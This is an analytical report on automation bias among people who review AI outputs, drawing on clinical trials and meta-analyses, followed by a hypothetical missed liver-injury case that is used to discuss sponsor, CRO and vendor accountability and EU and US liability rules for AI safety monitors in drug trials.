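The clearest way to measure automation bias is to give people deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

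The doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases for the doctors with flawed recommendations and 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

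The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably meaning ten times the odds), and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

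Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
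|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But the product didn't exist, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a tool they know.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial in ordinary practice. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is decent evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's content wholesale. It is weaker evidence on whether they would have caught a serious error, because the trial didn't include deliberately planted errors.

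It is hard to know how well these results transfer to trial monitoring. The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case and knew that every case contained something to diagnose, whereas a central monitor has less time and most of her records contain nothing to find. However, she can often check facts in the trial database. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If this holds for trial monitoring, a reviewer would be most reliable when checking a scan date and least reliable when judging whether a drug caused an event.

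### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

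Later work in health care is somewhat more positive. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. These teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed over to the other.

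*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out disagreements. The 70 US doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the scores of doctors using it. In an earlier study with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. The instructions therefore probably helped, though comparing two studies can't prove it.

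This suggests adding a person to an AI monitor where they can contribute something, such as by calling the hospital. If the reviewer only reads the same note as the model, and reads it less well, her corrections could make the results worse.

### The test with trial staff

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether human review catches the monitor's errors. The system searches clinical notes for six harms, including lung inflammation, from cancer drugs that activate the immune system. It records whether each harm is present, how severe it is and whether the clinician attributed it to the drug, and it highlights the supporting text.

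Sixteen research coordinators and one research nurse in a Boston health system reviewed 20 notes. Each person reviewed notes in a random order, some unaided and others with the AI's labels already filled in.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 7 min 8 s | 4 min 2 s |
| Reviews with all six current severity grades right | 19% | 26% |
| Individual current grades right | 76% | 81% |
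| Labels for the clinician's view of the cause right | 86% | 93% |
| Agreement on current grades, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades, second set of notes | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement here, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The improvement in individual grades could easily be due to chance, while the improvement in the cause labels almost certainly isn't.

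With AI help, agreement among staff rose far more than their accuracy did. They mostly gave the same grades, yet about a fifth of those grades were wrong, so they must often have made the same mistakes. The AI is the most likely source of these shared mistakes. Gallifant and colleagues think that staff anchored on its suggestions, and acknowledge that their study can't distinguish better consistency from complacency. To do that, they would need to plant errors in the AI's labels.

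A second reviewer is less useful when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose two people each miss 20% of serious events. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 4% of those events. If both miss the events that the AI missed, the figure rises to nearly 20%, and their close agreement looks like a sign of quality.

The staff were also more confident in their labels with AI, averaging 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.1 without it, and 15 of the 17 preferred working with it. That is good reason to expect them to use the system, but it doesn't show that they would notice its errors. There would be many to notice, since the system's severity grades matched human review in only 62% of 884 new notes when Gallifant and colleagues ran it silently.

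The other randomised evidence from trial staff concerns recruitment. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Guido and colleagues found that people working with AI screened patients for cancer trials as accurately as people reading charts by hand, and much faster. There seems to be no published experiment in which trial monitors or drug safety staff received deliberately wrong AI output.

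### How many flags can one person read?

Suppose a central monitor covers several trials that produce 5,000 notes a week, and 1% of the notes describe important deviations. She has ten hours a week to review flagged notes. The table compares three classifiers with 80% recall, so each finds 40 of the 50 deviations. The last column assumes that reviewing a note takes four minutes, as it did for Gallifant's staff with AI help.

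| Specificity | Flags a week | Precision | Flags per hour | Time per flag | Hours needed at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 45% | 9 | 6 min 40 s | 6 |
| 95% | 288 | 14% | 29 | 2 min 5 s | 19 |
| 80% | 1,030 | 4% | 103 | 35 s | 69 |

Gallifant's staff were checking for six kinds of harm, so some flags would take much less than four minutes to review. But 35 seconds is barely enough to open and read a note, let alone look up a scan date.

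Low precision can also make the reviewer less attentive, even if she is conscientious. With the third classifier, she could dismiss every flag unread and be right 96% of the time, and she would learn from experience that careful reading usually just confirms a false alarm.

A very accurate monitor can cause a similar problem. AHRQ, a US government agency for research on health care quality, warns of a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians may become less watchful because AI models rarely make errors, and so miss the few that occur. CIOMS similarly says that in drug safety, people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. AHRQ also links automation bias to time pressure and high workload.

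A more accurate monitor is usually still worth having, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one monitor mislabels 10% of records and its reviewer catches 80% of those errors, leaving 2% of records wrong. Another mislabels 1%, and its bored reviewer catches 30% of the errors, leaving 0.7% wrong. Review in the second case corrects only 0.3% of records, so a sponsor shouldn't count on it when estimating the risk.

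### Is a clinician in the loop a failsafe?

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ on 15 May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that human review is not a reliable safeguard against AI errors. In their example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she could be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Accepting the flag is therefore easier, even when her own judgement is correct.

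The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. This safeguard works only if clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in complex systems whose workings they can't see. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call that assumption fragile, because clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention.

In a Lancet article summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approval. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* adds that clinicians may make hundreds of decisions a day and mostly lack the statistical training to understand the systems they supervise.

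In a commentary presented in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say that a clinician's involvement isn't enough by itself. Human judgement can protect patients if the person knows the system, has time to assess its output, and has the authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

A sponsor can provide these conditions more easily than a busy clinic can. Reviewing data is the central monitor's job, and the sponsor decides how many flags she gets and whether she may overrule them. Ruth's investigator, like the doctor in the BMJ example, is in a harder position because a flag about Ruth's cough may arrive between appointments on a full day.

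A central monitor also has an incentive to accept flags. If she dismisses a true flag, she has made a visible mistake, but if she passes a false one on to the hospital, somebody else loses 20 minutes. She may therefore accept too many, which protects participants but wears out coordinators.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right that review isn't a failsafe, and their argument is even stronger for unflagged records, because none of the four conditions helps a reviewer with a record she never sees. Review can still be well worth having, since a reviewer who removes 80% of false flags saves hospitals a lot of work.

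Some critics want to rely less on reviewers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal that hospitals give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles for now, with training and support. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that works without constant supervision. For an AI monitor, that would mean setting the required recall as if there were no reviewer. This seems sensible even when there is one, because reviewing flags can't raise recall.

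### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, the AI's judgement can't anchor theirs. The argument for this remedy is stronger than the evidence for it. In Everett's trial, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own answer first. The two groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly, and the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

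The trial can't show whether consulting the AI before or after answering protects doctors better against a wrong AI answer, because the AI's answers were usually good and seeing them early mostly helped. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

The trial also found that doctors' answers could influence the AI. When doctors went first, the AI received their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A sponsor can avoid this by running the model before the reviewer starts and hiding the result until the review is finished.

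Hiding the AI monitor's label from a reviewer lets her judge independently only if her queue contains both flagged and unflagged records. If the queue contains only flagged records, she knows every record's label without seeing it.

A sponsor that required reviewers to judge every note before seeing the AI's output would lose most of the time the AI saves. Gallifant's staff needed about seven minutes per note without AI and four with it. Requiring an independent judgement makes more sense for a random share of the queue, or for the most serious events.

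### Unflagged records and known test cases

Reading a random sample of unflagged records is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at missed cases. It is much more useful for estimating how many cases the monitor misses than for finding them. In the 1,000-record example, a reviewer who read 100 of the 910 unflagged records would find about one of the ten missed deviations, raising recall from 80% to 82%. The benefit comes from the changes the sponsor then makes to the monitor, such as lowering the threshold or correcting the prompt.

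A sponsor can test reviewers by giving them records for which experts have agreed on the answer, attaching a wrong AI label, and seeing whether they correct it. CIOMS suggests using simulated false positives in a training environment to combat automation bias. The sponsor should also include false negatives, such as a hospital admission that the AI has labelled "no adverse event", because these errors are more dangerous.

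A few test cases give only a rough estimate of how many errors one reviewer catches. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74–85%. Test cases in the live queue would give a more realistic result than a training exercise, and they would make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert. But the software would have to remove them before anyone sent a query to a hospital or reported an invented reaction to the FDA. There seem to be no trials of this method in drug safety or clinical trial monitoring.

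### Warning the reviewer

A newer randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

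This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but the true benefit could be very small, and the trial can't show which of the two warnings helped. The traffic light also can't flag a mistake that the three models share with ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so there were far more errors to catch than there would be in a working system.

Explanations are a less reliable warning. Gallifant's participants valued the highlighted text because they could check a label without rereading the whole note. But *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Highlighting also can't direct a reviewer to a sentence that the AI overlooked.

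### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Reviewers would have more time for each case if they saw only the difficult ones, as in Norén's example of coding medicine names. In *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, Kern (2026) built a system of this kind to identify people who might be eligible for an early cancer trial. Prescreening happens before a participant joins, but the same design could work for protocol deviations.

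TrialTriage works in five steps.

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a short description of a patient and extracts seven facts, such as age, diagnosis and liver test results.
2. Ordinary software compares these with the trial's limits and classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous.
3. If a fact is missing or unclear, the system emails the investigator and asks for it.
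4. The language model reads the reply, and the software classifies the patient again.
5. If nobody answers within 24 hours, the system sends a reminder. After another 24 hours, it hands the case over for manual review.

The system classes a case as ambiguous if one of the seven facts is missing or vague. This rule is useful because anyone can check it and it doesn't depend on the language model's reported confidence. The email also requests a specific piece of information, which is a better use of an investigator's time than asking whether the AI was right. In Ruth's trial, a similar system could ask whether the CT scan from her hospital admission showed her tumours clearly.

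All 90 test cases were synthetic. Three language models wrote 30 cases each, using the same seven criteria as the software, and each case was two or three sentences long. At first, TrialTriage's results didn't match more than half of the answers for one set, because the software recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern corrected this and ran the final test on the same cases, and TrialTriage classified all 90 correctly. The perfect score therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but not how well the system would read real medical records.

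Five experienced reviewers classified 30 of the cases by hand, taking about 20 seconds per case, and made five errors in 150 classifications. Two reviewers accepted the same 83-year-old patient although the age limit was 80, and another overlooked a missing bilirubin result. Software is well suited to catching errors like these.

Kern tested the email exchange with the investigator on far fewer cases, only six, and played the investigator himself. He supplied the missing facts for four cases, which the system then classified as eligible. He gave useless answers for the other two, which the system correctly left as ambiguous. Nobody has shown that a busy investigator would reply accurately or within 48 hours.

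Routing also can't catch an error when the answer appears certain. If the language model takes a bilirubin result from last year's note and treats it as current, all seven facts are present and nobody gets an email. TrialTriage requests the investigator's approval of every classification at the end, but a long list of mostly correct answers encourages the cursory approval that Abulibdeh and colleagues describe.

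### Limits on workload and records of overrides

A workload cap protects the time available for each flag. At four minutes each, a reviewer can check about 150 flags in ten hours. If the monitor raises 288, the sponsor can add staff, raise the threshold for low-risk deviations or stop flagging some of them. It shouldn't leave the choice to the reviewer, who would either rush through all 288 or leave 138 unread. Possible serious events should be reviewed first, and any flags above the cap should be recorded as unreviewed. The case for caps rests on what is known about time pressure, as there seem to be no trials that compare different limits.

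Sponsors can also log what the AI suggested, what the reviewer decided and how long each decision took. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health care facilities, recommends structured override protocols against automation bias, but offers no evidence on how well they work. A log can show that a reviewer accepts 99% of suggestions after five seconds each, but not whether she was wrong to accept them, because the AI may have been right 99% of the time. Her results on test cases with known answers would help to settle that.

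A badly designed log could increase automation bias. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to override the AI but can accept its answer with one click, agreeing is easier, as in the BMJ's thyroid example. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases would be fairer. The log also has to last for years, because an inspector may ask about a decision long after it was made. The version of the software that Kern used kept its records for up to seven days.

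A sponsor could combine several of these remedies in one queue. Suppose the central monitor has the classifier with 99% specificity, which raises 90 flags a week. Adding 50 random unflagged notes and ten test cases would bring her queue to 150 items, which would fill her ten hours at four minutes each. If she judged a random third of them before seeing the AI's label, at seven minutes each, she would need 12.5 hours. She would find a missed deviation among the 50 unflagged notes only about once every ten weeks, so the sponsor would have to explain why she should keep reading them.

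## Who is accountable when a monitor errs?

If an AI monitor misses a harm, regulators will look first to the sponsor, even if one company built the software and another ran it. Under the international standard, a sponsor can delegate the work but keeps ultimate responsibility. An injured participant may have claims against several companies, and new EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make it easier to claim against the maker of the software.

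The reviewer who approved the monitor's output is the easiest person to blame, but this is often unfair because the reviewer may have had no way to see the error.

### A missed pattern of liver injury

Suppose a drug company tests a new arthritis tablet at 30 hospitals in Europe and the United States. It hires a contract research organization (CRO) to review safety, and the CRO uses an AI monitor that a software vendor first sold in January 2027. Every night the monitor checks the hospitals' notes for signs of liver injury.

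In May 2027, four participants at four hospitals have blood tests that suggest liver damage. Local laboratories did the tests, so the results appear only in the free text of the notes. The monitor scores these notes 0.22, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.41, all below the threshold of 0.5, so nobody at the CRO reads them. On Friday 28 May, Priya, a safety reviewer at the CRO, opens and approves a weekly report that lists no possible liver injuries.

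Two weeks later, Daniel, a participant at a fifth hospital, has liver failure and needs a transplant. If someone had connected the four earlier cases, the sponsor could have ordered extra blood tests for everyone, and Daniel would probably have stopped the tablet in time.

"Who is accountable?" could mean any of four questions here, and they can have different answers.

| Question | Who decides | What the answer depends on |
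|---|---|---|
| Who broke a rule? (regulatory responsibility) | FDA or a European regulator | Each party's duties and records |
| Who owes damages? (civil liability) | A court | Fault or a defective product, and whether it caused the injury |
| Who pays for Daniel's care? (compensation) | The sponsor's policy, an insurer or national law | Usually whether the trial caused the injury |
| Who should have acted differently? (moral blame) | Anyone who looks at the case | What each person knew and could change |

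### What each party had to do

The sponsor has the widest duties. In E6(R3), ICH makes it responsible for evaluating the drug's safety throughout the trial, including combining safety information where appropriate and reviewing it promptly. That review should have connected the four cases. The US regulation on trials of unapproved drugs, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 21*, also requires sponsors to ensure proper monitoring and promptly tell FDA and all participating investigators about significant new risks.

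Using AI doesn't reduce these duties. FDA's 2025 draft guidance states that sponsors remain responsible for meeting legal requirements "regardless of the technology utilized". This appears in a footnote about the safety of marketed drugs, so it doesn't directly address trials, but it would be strange if a sponsor could blame its software only before a drug is approved.

The CRO's duties depend on what it agreed to do. Under the US rule in LegalFix's *§ 312.52*, a CRO that takes on a sponsor's obligation must comply with the regulations for that obligation. If it doesn't, the FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor.

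Each of the four investigators had to read their own participant's results, provide care and report whatever the protocol required. They could all have done this correctly without seeing the pattern. But Daniel's investigator may be at fault. ICH makes investigators responsible for timely review of data that affect safety, including results from outside laboratories. If Daniel had an abnormal blood test on 20 May and his investigator didn't read it, the investigator failed him, whatever the monitor did.

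The ethics committee reviews safety updates during the trial, but it doesn't read hospital notes, and nobody told it about the four cases. ICH's list of documents for the committee doesn't specifically mention the monitoring plan, so the committee may not have known that the trial used AI.

The vendor has the fewest direct duties. ICH expects service providers to manage quality and report incidents that might affect participants' safety, and it expects the sponsor to oversee subcontractors as well. In the United States, a vendor that only licenses software to a CRO probably hasn't taken on any of the sponsor's obligations, so FDA would have little direct authority over it. FDA sent its warning letter about AI in drug manufacturing to Purolea, the company that had used the AI.

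After Daniel's injury, the sponsor should also act promptly under E6(R3) to protect the other participants, find the root cause and correct it. If the failure amounts to serious noncompliance, the sponsor should notify the regulator, the ethics committee or both, depending on local rules.

### What a contract can transfer

ICH lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its trial activities to a service provider, but the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for them. The US rule, however, lets a sponsor transfer "responsibility for any or all of the obligations" to a contract research organization (CRO). The transfer must be in writing, and if it covers only some obligations, the document must describe each one. The sponsor keeps any obligation the document doesn't describe.

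A sponsor that had transferred all its obligations to the CRO could therefore argue that only the CRO should answer to FDA for the missed pattern. FDA has adopted E6(R3), but FDA guidance isn't legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*). The argument would still be risky, because the sponsor chose the CRO and FDA would want to know how the sponsor had supervised it.

A dispute over the contract's wording seems more likely. Suppose the contract gives the CRO "review of individual safety reports" and doesn't mention searching for patterns across hospitals or validating software. Under the US rule, the sponsor still has both jobs, perhaps without realising it. ICH also expects the responsible party to ensure that computer systems are validated for the trial, including systems developed by other companies. Presentation slides from the European Medicines Agency likewise describe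 the sponsor as responsible for the systems it puts in place.

For an AI monitor, the contracts should at least require:

- the vendor to announce model updates in advance and disclose known weaknesses
- the CRO to get the sponsor's approval before it changes the threshold or the prompt
- both companies to tell the sponsor about missed events within a fixed time
- both companies to give the sponsor and inspectors access to test results and logs, including after the contract ends

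Contracts often also include an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover another's losses. An indemnity can determine which company pays for Daniel's injury, but it doesn't change which company FDA holds responsible.

### What would an inspector need to see?

An inspector would need at least seven records for each note to find out why the monitor missed the four cases. The right-hand column shows what the records might reveal in this case.

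| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor installed an update on 3 May |
| Input | The exact text that reached the model, which may be shorter than the original note |
| Score | 0.22, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.41 |
| Threshold | 0.5, which the CRO had raised from 0.3 in April |
| Reviewer | Priya, who saw only the weekly summary |
| Time | She opened the report at 16:52 and approved it at 16:54 |
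| Reason | "No flags this week" |

The threshold matters more than Priya's two minutes, although those look bad. Suppose the vendor had tested the monitor at a threshold of 0.3 and measured a recall of 90%, and the CRO then raised the threshold to reduce false flags. At 0.3, the monitor would have flagged two of the four notes, and two possible liver injuries in a month might have prompted a doctor to look for others.

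The threshold may not fully explain the misses. Even at 0.3, the monitor would have missed two cases out of four. With a recall of 90%, it would miss two or more out of four only about 5% of the time, so the inspector should also check the model version and the input. The May update might have lowered the scores, or the software might have cut off long notes before the blood results. Without the stored input, the inspector couldn't tell whether the model misinterpreted the results or never received them.

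The logs have to cover unflagged notes, because a system that saves details only when it raises a flag would have no record of the four missed cases. The sponsor also needs to know who changed the threshold, when and why. If the vendor has retired the old model, nobody can run the notes through it again, and the saved scores may be the only evidence of what it did.

ICH already expects trial systems to record workflow actions, preserve the original entry when someone changes data, save unambiguous times automatically, and keep the audit trail switched on. These provisions don't specifically mention scores or thresholds, so a sponsor should ask the vendor for them before the trial starts. CIOMS includes traceability and version control in its chapter on governance and accountability for AI in drug safety.

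### Is the monitor high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, but most classifiers that monitor clinical trials probably don't count as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The European Commission doesn't seem to have said how it would classify trial monitors, so their status has to be worked out from these two categories.

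Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the areas in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit, health insurance and law enforcement. Clinical trial monitoring isn't among them, but workforce management is, so a CRO that used the monitor to rate individual employees might bring it into the high-risk category.

The monitor's purpose determines whether it is a medical device. Software that searches notes for patterns on a sponsor's behalf probably isn't one, but software that advises an investigator to stop a particular participant's treatment might be. It could then be high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

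A vendor might also rely on the Act's exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This argument is weaker for a commercial product that sponsors also use to meet their safety reporting duties.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explain that it postponed the high-risk requirements but left many others in place.

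| Requirements | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

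Even if the monitor in Daniel's trial were high-risk, the requirements wouldn't yet have applied in May 2027. They would apply to it later only if its design changed significantly after the relevant date.

### Could Daniel sue the vendor?

If Daniel's hospital is in the EU, he may be able to claim compensation from the monitor's vendor. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including cloud software, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Daniel would have to prove that the monitor was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the vendor was careless.

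Several of the directive's rules would help him:

- When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A safety monitor arguably has that purpose.
- If Daniel presents a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the case is still too technically complex for him to prove, the court presumes a defect or a causal link when he shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut this.
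- The vendor can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if its own software update caused it.
- The vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes Daniel.

Priya's approval wouldn't protect the vendor either. Under the directive, someone else's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, even if it contributed to the damage. Without this rule, any vendor could add an approval button and argue that the human should have caught the error.

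Daniel could still lose. A monitor with 90% recall misses one case in ten, so a miss doesn't by itself prove a defect. The vendor would say that its product worked at a threshold of 0.3 and that the CRO chose 0.5. Daniel could reply that safe software would have warned the CRO how many more cases the higher threshold would miss. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

The CRO could count as the manufacturer if it substantially modified the monitor outside the vendor's control and then put it into service. Using a threshold setting the vendor provides probably isn't such a modification, but retraining the model without the vendor's consent might be. A sponsor that builds a monitor for its own use can also be a manufacturer under the directive.

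The directive generally doesn't cover services (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), so it probably doesn't cover Priya's review. To sue the CRO for careless work, Daniel would normally have to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in national laws, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

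Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rights, because an EU directive doesn't normally let people sue private companies until then. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted the directive by June 2026. Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson.

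The old rules still apply to products on the market before 9 December 2026 but, according to Mondaq's article, a substantial modification or update can bring a product under the new ones. Vendors often update AI monitors, so many monitors could come under the new rules.

The directive doesn't cover the United Kingdom. The UK's Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software in October 2026, but the consultation runs until January 2027 and the proposal isn't law.

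In the United States, Daniel's claim would mostly depend on state law. In FDAnews' *Sponsors' Delegation Won't Transfer Liability to CROs*, the lawyer Elaine Tseng warns that sponsors can't transfer potential liability by delegating work. The CRO's part in the error therefore wouldn't necessarily protect the sponsor, but this is one lawyer's view of outsourcing in general, not a ruling about AI.

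### Who pays for Daniel's transplant?

Daniel may not have to win a lawsuit to get his treatment paid for. ICH expects the consent form to explain what compensation or treatment is available after a trial-related injury. It also expects the sponsor to have a policy on treatment costs that follows local law. Under a typical policy, he would need to show that the tablet or a trial procedure injured him, but not that the AI monitor should have noticed the earlier cases.

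Daniel's compensation could depend on where he joined the trial. EU law requires member states to have systems for compensating people injured in drug trials. US federal rules don't require sponsors to pay, but if a trial carries more than minimal risk, the consent form must explain whether compensation or treatment is available. In either place, the form shouldn't ask Daniel to give up his legal rights.

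Quick payment is good for Daniel, but it may mean that nobody investigates the monitor. The insurer only needs to know that the tablet damaged his liver. The sponsor still has to find out why nobody saw the pattern, because other participants are taking the same tablet.

### Should Priya take the blame?

Priya's name is on the report, so she is easy to blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Their paper is about patient care, but a reviewer at a CRO can end up in the same position. Some researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the reviewer takes the blame and protects the companies that designed the system.

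In Daniel's case, that criticism seems right. The four notes weren't in Priya's report, so she wouldn't have found them even if she had studied it for an hour. She didn't set the threshold and may not have known that it had changed. If the CRO fired her, her replacement would approve the same kind of report.

But Priya deserves some blame if the report included a table with the four abnormal blood results and she approved it without reading the table, because she could have prevented the injury. If her manager had given her 60 reports to approve that afternoon, the manager also deserves a good part of the blame.

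There is also a good argument for making a named person responsible for the decision. Otherwise, the sponsor can blame the CRO, the CRO can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the CRO's threshold. Each may be partly right, and Daniel's family may never get an explanation. Unlike software, a person can be ashamed of a mistake or lose their job over it. Someone who expects to answer for the monitor's errors has a reason to ask awkward questions before the trial starts, and can refuse to sign off on it.

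In the US, a sponsor applying to test a drug must give the FDA the name and title of the person responsible for monitoring the trial and of whoever is responsible for reviewing safety information. Both requirements still apply when the sponsor uses an AI monitor.

These arguments are compatible if the named person has real control. The person accountable for the missed pattern should be someone senior at the sponsor, such as the doctor in charge of safety, who can reject a threshold, pay for more reviewers or switch the monitor off. Priya should answer only for how well she reviews what she receives.

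A senior doctor might also sign without understanding the system. The sponsor could make this less likely by asking the doctor to sign a specific statement, such as "Nobody will read notes that score below 0.5, and we don't know how many liver injuries this will miss." Most doctors would hesitate to sign that, and some would ask for the threshold to go back to 0.3.

### Should the sponsor tell participants about the AI?

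ICH's list of topics for the consent discussion includes how the sponsor will handle participants' data and who may see their medical records, but not AI monitoring. If hospital notes go to an outside AI vendor, the sponsor should probably tell participants, even if the vendor never learns their names. An ethics committee can ask for more information than the list requires.

The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system would cover a chatbot that asks Daniel about his symptoms, but probably not a monitor that reads his notes in the background, because he never interacts with the monitor.

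The MRCT Center, a clinical trials research centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, may offer more detailed advice, but its 2025 framework wasn't written for trials like Daniel's, which tests a tablet. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research* describes the framework as a way to help ethics committees review trials in which AI is the experimental treatment.

In February 2026, the centre and WCG Clinical, a company that sells ethics reviews, held the first meeting of a task force on AI used to run trials. The task force plans to cover topics including data management, each party's responsibilities and best practices for monitoring AI systems. The centre has published an article on AI in recruitment, but doesn't yet list any finished guidance from the task force.

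The main argument against telling participants that the classifier can miss injuries is that consent forms are already too long. Sponsors don't normally tell participants which statistical software they use, and most participants couldn't judge whether a recall of 90% is good. A sponsor could also use the warning as an excuse, by claiming that an injured participant had accepted the risk of a missed injury.

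Disclosure matters more when the AI replaces a check that participants expect a person to make. Daniel might reasonably have assumed that somebody at the company was reading the notes about side effects. One or two sentences in the form would correct this and give participants something useful to do: "Software screens your study notes for possible side effects, and staff may not read every note. Please tell your study doctor about any new symptom, even if you have mentioned it before."

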